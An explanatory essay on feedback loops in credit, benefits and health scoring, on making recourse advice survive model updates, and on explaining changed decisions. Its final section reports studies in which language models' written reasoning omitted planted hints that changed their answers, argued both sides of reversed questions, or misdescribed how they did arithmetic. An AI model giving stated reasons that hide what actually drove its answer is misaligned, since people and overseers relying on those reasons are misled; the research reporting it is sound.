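A lender finds out when it has approved someone who can't repay, but usually not when it has refused someone who would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the label (the known outcome) exists only for the cases the system selected. Employers likewise see how well people work only if they hire them.

Suppose a lender approves 600 applicants, of whom 30 default, and refuses 400, of whom 360 would have repaid. In hindsight it made 390 wrong decisions, but its records show only the 30 mistaken approvals. If it retrains its model on those records, it may learn to refuse more people like the 30, but it gets no evidence for approving more people like the 360, who could include Rosa every year.

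An institution that checks only the cases it rejects won't find the ones it wrongly accepts. In the credit pipeline described in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), analysts review every case that an AI agent flags but only 5 percent of those it clears. If the agent wrongly flags 20 cases and wrongly clears another 20, the analysts will see all 20 false alarms but, on average, only one of the missed cases. Adjusting the agent to reduce the mistakes they see would probably make it flag too few cases.

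### Evidence from real and simulated people

Every month, Scotland's public health agency recalculates almost everyone's SPARRA score, which estimates their risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Family doctors can see their patients' scores and use them to plan care, so one month's score may affect a patient's health and therefore later scores.

In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) used the health records of about 4.8 million people to develop version 4 of the score. They took each person's record at up to three dates in 2016 and 2017 and checked whether an emergency admission or death followed within a year, which happened in 9 percent of cases. They then compared the 50,000 people each version rated at highest risk. About 4,000 more people in version 4's group than in the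 earlier version's later had an emergency admission.

This suggests that version 4 is better at finding people who need help. But doctors could already see the version 3 scores, and may have kept some of version 3's high-risk patients out of hospital. Part of the difference could therefore come from admissions that version 3 helped prevent, and the comparison can't show how much. Liley and colleagues also used one fixed model to recalculate people's scores over time. On average, the people who started with the highest scores had lower ones later. Good care could have contributed to this, but extreme scores also tend to fall just because a bad spell passes.

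Retraining a model on the records of patients who received extra care could undo the benefit of that care. Suppose a patient has a 40 percent risk of admission without extra care and 20 percent with it. The old version of the model predicts 40 percent, and the doctor provides the care. A new version, trained on the records of similar patients who received the care, predicts 20 percent. If the doctor takes this to mean that the patient no longer needs the care and stops it, the risk goes back up to 40 percent.

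Pagan and colleagues measured the effects of feedback loops directly, but only in a simulation. They simulated a video platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one of which was less interested in a particular video. In one run, users left if the platform didn't recommend the video to them, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89.

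In another run, the platform started with a model that had no information about its users and could learn only from those who got the recommendation. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed poor for much longer for the other group. They eventually improved because a few members of that group happened to score high enough to get the recommendation. In a third run, the loop was helpful because the clicks that followed the platform's recommendations corrected records that had initially understated one group's interest.

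Pagan and colleagues chose the rules that produced these results, so the results don't show how often loops harm real borrowers. Two other studies of repeated decisions also simulated how people would respond. Perdomo and colleagues started from a real data set, while *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) used wholly or partly artificial data.

### Finding and breaking loops

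A lender can look for some feedback loops by following people who scored just above and just below its threshold. If the threshold is 600, applicants at 602 and 598 are nearly alike, so if the scores of many such pairs are far apart two years later, the decision probably caused the difference. This method doesn't require the lender to change anyone's decision, but it needs many people near the threshold and reveals little about those far from it.

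The lender can learn whether the people it refuses would repay only by approving some of them. If it approves a random 5 percent of the 400 it would otherwise refuse, 20 people get loans and about 18 repay. That result is promising but not conclusive, because even if only 75 percent of the refused applicants would repay, a sample of 20 would include at least 18 who repay about 9 percent of the time. The lender would need several rounds, and even more to learn about a small group such as bakers.

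Some randomly approved borrowers will default and end up in debt, so the lender should keep these loans small and agree in advance to write off the losses. Random approvals also leave some loops in place, because the other 380 people still go without a loan. A benefits agency can do better by thoroughly re-examining a random sample of refusals, because whether Amina is disabled doesn't depend on whether the agency pays her. In Scotland, health officials could introduce a new score to doctors' practices in random order and compare admissions while some practices are still without it.

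Removing inputs that record the lender's own decisions is cheaper. If the 5-point penalty came from a count of past refusals, deleting the count would remove the penalty. But this wouldn't restore Rosa's lost sales, and other inputs, such as a credit history that is short because lenders kept refusing her, can carry the same information. Developers may also deliberately include a system's earlier output. Version 4 of SPARRA, for example, uses the version 3 score as a feature.

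Causal modelling is used to estimate what would have happened after a different decision. A simple version predicts Rosa's risk of default separately for each interest rate, so the lender can see how much of the risk comes from the rate itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that this might solve the problem of high rates causing defaults, but not that of customers changing their behaviour in response to the model.

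Hu and Zhang go further with a diagram in which a person's current circumstances and the lender's decision both affect their later circumstances. They use it to estimate how belonging to a disadvantaged group affects a later decision through earlier ones, then train the model to limit that effect. Both steps depend on the diagram being accurate. The necessary data may also be missing. A lender that has always charged bakers high rates has no record of how they would do at low ones, though it could get that data by offering low rates to some bakers at random.

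### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops, but the European Commission's *Article 15* limits it to high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into ...". Developers of these systems must eliminate the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the input for later operations, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also address any such loops with appropriate measures.

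The Act's introduction, as given in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, says that systems for credit scoring and for deciding on essential public benefits should count as high-risk. The rules for such systems apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

A fixed model can widen a gap from 4 points to 64 without learning anything, so the rule on feedback loops wouldn't apply to it. Article 15 separately requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. This requirement might cover some feedback loops in fixed models, but it doesn't mention them.

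What happens is less clear when a lender replaces its model every year with a newly trained one. The lender could argue that neither version continues to learn, although its past refusals limit the training data just as they would for a model that updated every night. It could also dispute that its outputs are biased, since exactly 20 percent of bakers defaulted, as predicted.

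## Does advice on getting a better decision survive a model update?

When Rosa's lender refuses her, it could also tell her what would get her approved, so that she can work towards it instead of falling further behind. Researchers call such advice to a rejected person *recourse*. But following the advice takes time, and the lender may change its model before she applies again. *Durable recourse* is advice that still works after the person has acted on it and the model has changed.

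Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) point out in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that a loan may be one step in a larger plan. Someone may need the loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. A refusal disrupts the whole plan, and the person can only make a new one if they know what would change the decision. If a model update makes that advice wrong without warning, they can spend months following it and be no closer to the loan.

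### The smallest change that works

Most recourse methods start from a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes what would have to be different about a person for the model to decide the other way. Such an explanation doesn't always make good advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the example of a student who learns which two answers would have turned a failed exam into a pass. The explanation is true, but it will hardly help the student retake the exam a week later. *From Explanation to Recommendation* argues for a similar distinction, treating recourse as a problem of what to recommend rather than what to explain.

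König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, write the search for a counterfactual explanation as a minimisation problem:

x* = the x′ that minimises c(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = 1

Here x is the person's current facts, x′ is a changed version of them, c measures how hard it is to get from x to x′, and h(x′) = 1 means that the model's output is an approval. The solution is the easiest set of changes that leads to an approval.

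Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom 4S + 10Y is at least 100, where S is savings in thousands of dollars and Y is completed years in the current job. Leila has $10,000 in savings and has completed four years, so she scores 80 and the lender refuses her. She could reach 100 by saving another $5,000 or by staying in her job for two more years. If waiting a year is as much of a burden to her as saving $4,000, waiting two years is as much of a burden as saving $8,000. The lender therefore advises her to increase her savings to $15,000.

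Software that searches for advice needs limits on what a person can change, or it can produce advice such as "lower their age", an example from *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023). Under those limits, it may find no advice for some people, because nothing they can change would get them a better decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) suggests that institutions audit their models for such cases.

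Leila saves the $5,000 in eight months, before completing her fifth year. By then the lender has retrained its model, and the new rule is 3.6S + 11Y. She now scores 54 + 44 = 98, and the lender refuses her again. If it had told her to reach $16,000, she would have scored 101.6.

The lender's advice was correct at the time, but it was fragile because it recommended only the smallest change that would get Leila approved. That change puts her exactly on the model's threshold, where the slightest shift against her would reverse the decision. One definition of recourse quoted in *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) is a person's ability to get the outcome they want "from a fixed model", but few lenders use one model for long.

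### When circumstances change

Advice can also stop working even when the rule stays the same. Suppose Leila saves $5,000 as planned, but a rent increase costs her $1,000 she would otherwise have kept. She ends up with $14,000, and her score under the original rule is 96.

*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model that never changes. The advice would still work if people could set every relevant fact to the recommended value, whatever else happened. If Leila had aimed for a balance of $15,000 instead of an extra $5,000, the higher rent would have made her goal harder to reach, but she would still have got the loan. But people control only some of the facts. If she lost her job and found another, Y would drop to 0.

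A safety margin helps only up to a point. De Toni and colleagues proved that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail. They also added artificial trends to three data sets, two on loan approval and one on reoffending. In one of the loan data sets, where incomes followed a trend, a standard method's advice worked for 92 percent of people at the first test date, 54 percent ten time steps later and 15 percent after 50 steps. A larger margin raised the success rate after 50 steps to 39 percent but lowered it at the first test date to 78 percent.

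De Toni and colleagues' own method forecasts many possible futures for a person and looks for the easiest action that would work even in the worst of them. In the same data, its advice worked for 82 percent of people at first and 72 percent after 50 steps, although the second figure varied widely between runs. In the reoffending data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and after 50 steps the method's advice worked for 78 percent of people, compared with 87 percent for the standard method. They could not test any of this on real people who had reapplied, because banks rarely share such records.

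Recalculating the advice whenever someone returns to the lender doesn't solve the problem if the new advice also takes time to follow. Someone who has spent three years getting the recommended degree may hear that she now needs to raise her income by 10 percent, and the requirements may have changed again by the time she does.

### More followers than places

When applicants compete for a fixed number of places, advice can fail because too many people follow it. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PhD admissions. Four people apply for two places, and the two who get in score at least 0.51. The university tells the other two to reach 0.51, and both do. But two new people also apply the next year, and one of them scores higher than 0.51. Three applicants now meet last year's threshold, so one of the two who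 followed the advice is rejected again.

The researchers used a simulation to measure *feasibility*, the share of rejected people who manage to follow the advice and reapply, and *reliability*, the share of those people who then get in. If 100 people receive advice, 50 follow it and reapply, and 20 of those get in, feasibility is 50 percent and reliability is 40 percent. Standard methods, which tell people to reach the most recent threshold, had a reliability of about 40 percent.

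Ceccon and colleagues trained software to choose a better target by predicting how many people would reach it. The software could raise reliability above 80 percent, but only by setting higher targets that fewer people reached. This trade-off got worse when the advice had to last for five rounds instead of one, and when the recommended changes were harder to make.

A higher target doesn't create any places. Suppose it is so demanding that only 15 of the 100 people who received advice reach it, and 14 of them get in. Reliability rises to 93 percent, but six fewer of the 100 get a place than before. The benefit is that only one person has worked without getting a place, instead of 30.

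### When followers change the data

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König and colleagues imagine a company that uses a model to choose programmers for interviews. The model has learned that good programmers tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where people share code. The company tells some rejected applicants to get a degree and others to increase their activity. A degree teaches people something about programming, but free tools can generate GitHub activity automatically. If many applicants use them, activity will stop predicting skill, and the next model won't use it.

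Leila's lender could have the same problem with savings. An applicant can borrow $5,000 from a relative, show the lender the balance and then return the money. If enough people do this, savings will predict repayment less well, and the lender's next model may give savings less weight, as happened when the weight fell from 4 to 3.6.

König and colleagues call a recourse method *performatively valid* if this kind of retraining can't turn an approval into a refusal for people who follow the advice. Let x be a person's facts after following it, and let h_old and h_new be the decisions of the old and updated models, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The method is performatively valid if

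h_new(x) ≥ h_old(x)

for everyone it advises, no matter what share of the new training data comes from people who followed advice. The definition assumes that the updated model is the best possible one for the new data and that the threshold stays the same.

Validity is guaranteed if

P(qualified | x, followed advice) = P(qualified | x)

In other words, given a person's current facts, knowing whether they followed the advice must not help the model predict whether they are qualified. This condition can fail if the advice targets an effect of being qualified, such as GitHub activity, instead of a cause, such as education. It can also fail when the advice targets a cause, if the company used an effect to decide whom to reject.

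In the researchers' example of this second problem, half of all applicants have a degree, and 55 percent of those people are qualified. The company rejects applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and all of them then get a degree. The degree helps, but only 18 percent of them become qualified. Their lack of activity had shown that most of them were weak candidates, and their new records no longer show it. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, only 43 percent of the people with a degree are qualified. A model with a threshold of 50 percent then rejects everyone who has a degree, including people who already had one and never received advice.

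The company could avoid both problems by ignoring effects in both its model and its advice, provided that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. But this could make the model much less accurate. König and colleagues proved that a company whose advice targets only causes can still use effects to make decisions if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the hidden influences change randomly between applications, as the weather does when it affects a patient's mood on the day of an examination. The second is that information about people after the change reveals as much about the hidden influences as it did before, which is true of many simple formulas.

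They also compared methods on five artificial problems and a data set of college grades. One method looks for actions that make the person more likely to be qualified, and retraining didn't reduce the acceptance rate of people who followed its advice. Among people who followed the advice of standard methods, retraining cut the acceptance rate in the college data by nearly 80 percent. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the standard methods always recommended changing effects. The experiment shows how badly such advice can fail, but it doesn't measure how often lenders or universities give it.

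### Building in a margin

Several methods recommend changes that would take a person past the decision threshold, rather than just to it, to help the advice remain valid after the model is retrained. They differ mainly in how they set the extra margin.

ROAR assumes that the weights in the model's formula can change by up to a fixed amount, and finds the smallest change a person could make that would still work under the worst allowed combination of weights. If each of the lender's weights can change by 10 percent, the worst case for Leila is 3.6S + 9Y, and she needs about $17,800. In fact the lender gave more weight to years in the job, so about $15,600 would have been enough. For a neural network, ROAR first builds a simple formula that approximates the network for people like Leila. If the approximation is poor, the advice may not work even before the model changes.

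RobX tests a recommendation without assuming anything about the model's weights. It creates many slightly altered copies of the recommended facts and has the current model score them all. If the scores are too low on average or vary too much, RobX moves the recommendation towards a similar, securely approved example until it passes the test. In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) point out that RobX needs the model's probabilities to be accurate, and that someone has to tune the test for each data set.

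RNCE applies only to neural networks. It replaces each of the network's internal numbers with a small range, and accepts a recommendation only if following it would lead to the better decision for every combination of values in those ranges. This mathematically guarantees that the recommendation will still work after an update, but only if the update keeps every number within its range.

BetaRCE trains alternative models, for example on different samples of the same records, and counts how many would approve the recommended facts. It then uses that count to calculate a lower limit for the chance that another model of the same kind would approve them. With 32 models, unanimous approval is good evidence that this chance is above 90 percent, because at exactly 90 percent all 32 would approve only about 3 percent of the time (0.9^32).

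APΔS tests advice against random small changes to a network's internal numbers and gives a *probabilistic certificate*, a guarantee that holds with a stated level of confidence. To be 99.9 percent confident that the advice will survive at least 99.5 percent of such changes, it tests 1,378 of them. If the survival rate were 99.5 percent, the advice would have about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving all 1,378 (0.995^1378).

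Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, offer a different kind of certificate. Their method looks for recommendations that a whole range of plausible models would approve with high probability and little disagreement. If the average probability of approval is at least 1 − δ before an update, then after it

probability of approval ≥ (1 − δ) − 2 × √(D/2)

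D measures how far the update moves the range of plausible models. In one test, the researchers added 1 percent more data, which made D about 0.0003. The probability was 99.8 percent before the update, so the formula guaranteed at least 97.2 percent afterwards, and the actual figure was again 99.8. But the guarantee weakens quickly as D grows. With a starting probability of 95 percent, the guaranteed minimum falls below 50 percent once D exceeds about 0.1. A lender also can't calculate D for an update it hasn't made yet, so it can't tell Leila in advance what probability the certificate guarantees.

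### Eight kinds of model change

Developers usually test their methods against the kind of model change they designed them to handle. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore ran the same tests on six robust methods and two ordinary ones, using data on breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. For each data set, they trained five neural networks and had every method produce advice for up to 250 rejected cases per network. They then kept the original advice fixed while altering each network in eight ways, with 25 variants of each, which made 1,000 changed models per data set.

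| Kind of change | What the researchers did | Average share of predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap retraining | Drew a new random sample from the same training records | 4.9% |
| New architecture | Changed the number or size of the network's layers | 4.7% |
| New initialisation | Started training from different random numbers | 4.6% |
| Changed labels | Reversed 1, 5 or 10 percent of the recorded outcomes | 3.7% |
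| New training settings | Changed settings such as the size of each adjustment | 3.1% |
| More data | Added some or all of a reserve of records | 2.2% |
| Less data | Deleted 1, 5 or 10 percent of the records | 1.9% |
| Small parameter changes | Slightly altered the finished network's internal numbers | 0.95% |

RNCE and APΔS certify advice against small parameter changes, the kind of model change that altered the fewest predictions. These certificates give little assurance that the advice will survive retraining. On the breast tumour data, 94 percent of APΔS's advice survived small parameter changes, but only 11 percent survived a new initialisation and 16 percent a new architecture.

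The next table shows the average share of advice that survived across all eight kinds of change. The distance is the average change the advice required in each fact, relative to how much that fact typically varies between cases. The ordinary methods are the basic minimisation and a nearest-neighbour method, which looks for a similar case with a good outcome. RBR is a robust method that guards against shifts in the data around the threshold.

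| Method | Credit: survived | Credit: distance | Tumours: survived | Tumours: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic minimisation | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| RBR | 66.8% | 0.49 | 77.1% | 1.10 |
| ROAR | 92.7% | 0.48 | 94.9% | 1.23 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
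| RobX, balanced | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% | 2.62 |

Nearly half of the basic advice on credit failed after the model changed, even though no kind of model change altered more than about 5 percent of predictions on average. Basic advice minimises the change a person has to make, so everyone who follows it ends up at the decision threshold, where a model change has about an even chance of reversing the decision.

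RobX was the most reliable method, with at least 99.4 percent of its advice surviving in every test. Its strict version required the most change from people in all four data sets. On the credit data, the balanced version required more than twice as much change as the basic method, and the strict version required another 43 percent on top of that, with no visible gain in survival.

APΔS is an exception to the pattern that safer advice requires more change. On the credit data, its advice required the least change of any method, and 95 percent of it survived. Its poor result on the tumour data may have to do with how the researchers set it up. They measured how much each network's internal numbers moved in a small update and set APΔS to guard against changes of that size, which was about a sixth as large for tumours as for credit. In a small test on the tumour and diabetes data, they set it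 to guard against changes of a size typical of full retraining, and it couldn't produce any advice.

A method's survival rate can also be high because it excludes advice that failed on the original model. On the wine quality data, ROAR's survival rate was 93 percent, but only 73 percent of its advice worked on the original model. This means 68 percent of all its recommendations both worked at first and survived the update.

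Between 98 and 99 percent of RNCE's advice survived retraining and new architectures, far more than its certificate guaranteed. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks and warn that another procedure could produce many more failures.

The benchmark is good evidence that a method can withstand one kind of update and fail under another, but weaker evidence about what would happen to Leila. The credit data are the closest to her case, since a patient can't change a tumour by following advice. The researchers didn't check whether people could make the recommended changes, or how long it would take. All the updated models were also trained on the same pool of records, so the tests didn't cover rising rents, competition for places or applicants who borrow money from relatives. A method that survives every update in the benchmark could still fail for any of these reasons.

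### Should the lender be bound by its advice?

A lender could also make its advice durable by promising to accept people who follow it. Ceccon and colleagues, drawing on Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, argue that advice should either be permanent or carry an expiry date. They prefer an expiry date, and suggest basing it on how long people usually need to make the recommended changes. If that period is too short, the advice gives people a false sense of control. The researchers also compare advice that fails within its period to a broken promise. Even when their own software's advice is 95 percent reliable, one in 20 people who successfully follow it would still be rejected, unless a binding rule required the lender to accept them.

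Such programmes already exist. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2023) describes Path to Apple Card, which gives some rejected applicants for Apple's credit card a personal list of steps. One applicant had four months to pay off an old card and cut a debt of over $4,000 to under $670. Apple reported in January 2024 that more than 200,000 people had got the card after completing the programme.

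If Leila's lender had promised that its advice would hold for a year, it could keep that promise in several ways. It could accept anyone who completed the recommended steps, but then it would have to lend to Leila even if she had reached $15,000 and lost her job. Judging her by the old model would avoid this, because it also considers her job. But the old model can be harsher than the new one. Marcus, who has $2,000 in savings and nine years in his job, scored 98 under the old model, and the lender advised him to save another $500, but the new model would accept him as he is.

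| | Old model | New model | Accept if either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila, $15,000 and 4 years | 100, approved | 98, refused | Approved |
| Leila, $15,000 and a new job | 60, refused | 54, refused | Refused |
| Marcus, $2,000 and 9 years | 98, refused | 106.2, approved | Approved |

For a loan, the best of these rules is to accept anyone whom either the old or the new model accepts. The lender keeps its promise to Leila, Marcus benefits from the update, and the lender can still take a lost job into account. However, the lender has to keep a working copy of the old model until the last promise expires.

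A lender can also try to build the promise into the new model. Kostrzewa and colleagues mention a method that adds earlier advice to the training data, so that the next model learns to approve the people who follow it. A lender can't do this if another company manages the model. The method also trains the model on cases the lender has labelled as good without seeing whether anyone in that position repays.

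### What the promise costs

Honouring advice usually costs little when the old model was reasonable, because the people the new model would refuse are close to the threshold. Suppose the lender earns $500 on each loan that a customer repays and loses $4,000 on each default, so it breaks even if 11 percent default. Of 300 people who follow its advice, the new model would refuse 60, and 15 percent of those 60 would default. Lending to them would cost an average of $175 each, or $10,500, which is $35 for each person who followed the advice. If the old model had a serious flaw and 40 percent of the 60 would default, the cost would be $78,000. The lender should still bear most of that cost, since it gave the advice and Leila had no way of finding the flaw. But a loan she can't repay would hurt her too, so in that case the lender might do better to offer her a smaller loan or compensation for her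 effort.

The lender also gains from a reliable promise, because applicants have more reason to follow its advice. Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to an applicant and the steps take effort she values at $600. The steps are worthwhile if she is sure of success. With a 52 percent chance, the survival rate of the basic advice on credit, their expected value is only $520, and she would do better to ignore them.

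Olckers and Walsh found a less obvious cost, which falls on applicants who would have been accepted without any advice. In their model, a lender can accept people, reject them or accept them on condition that they complete certain steps, which make them better customers and deter some of the bad ones. Suppose a good customer earns the lender $100, a bad one loses it $400, and completing the steps adds $10 to the value of either. If 80 percent of good customers and 50 percent of bad ones would complete them, the lender's best policies are:

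| Chance that the applicant is a good customer | Without the option of steps | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 69% | Reject | Reject |
| 69% to 80% | Reject | Require steps |
| 80% to 94% | Accept | Require steps |
| Above 94% | Accept | Accept |

Someone with a 75 percent chance of being a good customer gains a way to get a card, but someone with a 90 percent chance has to spend months paying down debt to get a card the lender would otherwise have given them at once. To prevent that delay, a regulator could require lenders to offer steps toward approval only to people they would otherwise reject. This rule would be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily tell whom a lender would have accepted.

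### Gaming and people without advice

A binding promise also makes cheating more rewarding. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that applicants who know what a lender wants may follow its advice in bad faith. It adds that even honest followers make a model less accurate, because they gather near the threshold, where it makes most of its mistakes. De Toni and colleagues give the example of a university that scores applicants by the number of books their families own. An applicant could buy 1,000 books without getting any better at studying.

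Honouring such advice would be foolish, but the university should never have given it. König and colleagues advise institutions to recommend only changes that make people better borrowers or students, and an institution that has to keep its promises has good reason to do so. It can also make its conditions harder to fake. Leila's lender could require an average balance of $15,000 over six months, which a week's loan from a relative wouldn't provide. It could also exclude fraud from its promise.

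The fairness objection is harder to answer. Suppose Omar first applies after the update, with the same $15,000 and four years in his job as Leila. He scores 98 and is refused, while Leila gets a loan with the same score. This breaks path independence, just as a buffer zone does. But Leila has a claim that Omar lacks, because she spent eight months saving towards a target that the lender set. Her reliance claim is also stronger than Amina's, because the benefits agency never asked Amina to sign her lease.

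Until the promises expire, the lender could treat them alike by accepting everyone either model approves. Omar would then get his loan too, but the lender would take on many more of the risks it retrained its model to avoid. A cheaper improvement is to give every rejected applicant advice if it can find any. Path to Apple Card isn't open to everyone Apple rejects, so those left out get neither the card nor the chance to earn it.

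Not every institution can make such a promise. A prison can tell an inmate which courses count towards a lower risk score and guarantee credit for completing them. But it shouldn't promise a low-risk rating that will hold whatever it later learns about the inmate, because that could endanger others.

A university with 100 places cannot promise one to each of 150 people. It could reserve 30 places for people who followed its advice, but new applicants with better scores would lose out. It would be more honest to publish the share of applicants at each score who got in over the past few years, and to say that this is a forecast. A rejected student who learns that 60 percent of people with a certain score got in can decide whether another year of work is worth it.

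## What explanation is owed when a decision changes?

When Leila's lender refused her a second time, it could truthfully have told her that she scored 98 and needed 100, without mentioning that it had changed its formula while she was saving.

An institution explains a decision by comparing a person with a threshold or with other applicants, but to explain a change of decision, it has to compare the person's case with their earlier one and work out whether the person, the evidence, the model or chance made the difference. The answer affects what the person can usefully do next. Someone whose finances got worse can try to improve them, and someone with a false entry in their file can have it corrected. If the model changed, neither will help much, and the person may want to challenge the new rule.

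### Dividing up a fall of 45 points

Suppose a bank lets Nadia keep a credit line as long as she scores at least 600. She scored 640 last year and 595 this year, so the bank closes the line. Between the two reviews, she ran up a balance on a second card and the bank replaced its model. To separate the effects of these two changes, the bank scores last year's and this year's versions of her file with both the old and new models.

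| | Last year's facts | This year's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 640 | 630 |
| New model | 610 | 595 |

The bank can break down the fall from 640 to 595 in two ways. If it updates the facts first, the score falls by 10 points to 630, and the new model then takes off another 35. If it switches models first, the score falls by 30 points to 610, and the new facts take off another 15. The breakdowns differ because the new model deducts 15 points for the card balance instead of 10. The extra 5 points arise only because both the facts and the model changed, and they count towards whichever change comes second.

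Neither order is more correct than the other, so the bank takes the average:

due to the person: (10 + 15) / 2 = 12.5 points

due to the model: (35 + 30) / 2 = 32.5 points

The two figures add up to 45. This average is a *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. With three changes, such as new facts, a new model and a new data supplier, the bank would need eight scores and would average over the six possible orders of the changes.

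Without averaging, a bank could pick the order that suits it. Suppose the old model ignored card balances and gave both versions of Nadia's file 640, while the new model gives last year's file 640 and this year's 595. If the bank updates the facts first, it attributes the whole 45-point fall to the new model, but if it switches models first, it attributes the fall to the changes in Nadia's file. Averaging assigns 22.5 points to each, but that split is only a convention for dividing an effect that the two changes produced together. The bank would explain more by telling her that the new model counts card balances and the old one didn't.

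Each change's share of the fall in the score also doesn't show what caused the decision. In the original example, the new model accounts for 72 percent of the fall, but neither change alone would have closed Nadia's credit line. She would have kept it at 610 with only the new model, or at 630 with only the use of the second card. If the threshold had been 620, the new model would have closed the line even if she had never used the second card.

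This calculation treats every change in the file as a change in Nadia. If the card balance belongs to another customer with the same name, the 12.5 points come from bad evidence. The bank can separate the effect of real changes from that of errors by having someone check the changes, then scoring a third version of the file that contains only the confirmed ones.

Chance complicates the calculation if the scores come from a language model. Suppose repeated scores for the same file have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the bank runs each combination once, its estimate of the person's share also has a standard deviation of 10, almost as large as the 12.5 points it is trying to measure. Running each combination 25 times reduces the standard deviation to 2. The repeated runs might also show that the new model gives Nadia's current file 604 on average, in which case she lost her credit line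 because 595 was an unlucky draw.

### What the bank has to keep

The bank can do all this only if it has kept the inputs exactly as the model received them, a working copy of each model version, the thresholds in force at the time and the reasons it gave. Each copy has to include the software that prepares the data, since changing that software can change a score as much as changing the model. For a language model, the bank also needs the instructions, the sampling settings and any stored notes about the customer. A record of only the score and decision, such as "640, approved", is not enough because it contains no inputs to rescore.

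The bank can still give a partial explanation if some of its records are missing. If the supplier has retired the old model, the bank can run the new one on last year's file and follow one route, which attributes 30 points of the fall to the model and 15 to Nadia. If the bank has lost last year's file but kept the old model, it can follow the other route. If it has lost both, it has only the two original scores and can't divide the fall between the model and Nadia.

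Keeping old files reduces privacy. The bank could limit this by deleting each file once the time for appealing the next reassessment has passed.

### The same refusal for different reasons

Reasons can change even when the decision doesn't. Before Leila began adding to her savings, she had $10,000 and four years in her job. With S as savings in thousands of dollars and Y as years in the job, she would have scored 80 under both the lender's old formula (4S + 10Y) and its new one (3.6S + 11Y), and been refused either way. Suppose the lender finds its main reason by comparing her with a typical successful applicant, who has $16,000 and six years. Under the old formula, the main reason would be her savings, which put her 24 points behind, compared with 20 for her time in the job. Under the new one, it would be her time in the job, which put her 22 points behind, compared with 21.6 for her savings.

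| | Points lost on savings | Points lost on years in job | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 24 | 20 | Savings |
| New formula | 21.6 | 22 | Years in job |

Leila would first hear that she should save more, and then that she hadn't been in her job long enough. Anyone who checked only her score and the decision would miss this change in explanation.

Researchers have found the same effect in larger models. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2022), Black, Leino and Fredrikson trained neural networks that were identical except for their random starting conditions. The networks differed in some of their decisions and in which facts mattered for the same case. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel studied three sets of risk assessment data in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), and found that models with very similar overall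 accuracy sometimes gave contradictory explanations for the same person. Differences in the decisions were also an unreliable guide to differences in the explanations, so a lender that measures only churn can miss changes in the explanations.

When the reasons for a decision change, the change does the most harm to people who are acting on the earlier reasons. A lender that refuses someone again should therefore check whether its main reason has changed and, if so, tell the person. Black and colleagues found that combining the results of many networks made the explanations more consistent, but the combined system sometimes declined to give a decision.

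### When a language model gives the reason

A language model can write a fluent reason for every verdict, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it reflects the actual cause.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint was very probably the cause. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are old by now, and answering a question with a planted hint differs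 from deciding a benefits case. But the experiment shows that a detailed account of a model's reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to a reversal. The researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y, and then whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both questions and gave a coherent argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini did this for about 13 percent of the pairs, while the best reasoning models almost never did.

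Models can also misdescribe how they do simple tasks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked how it got the answer, the model said it had carried the 1.

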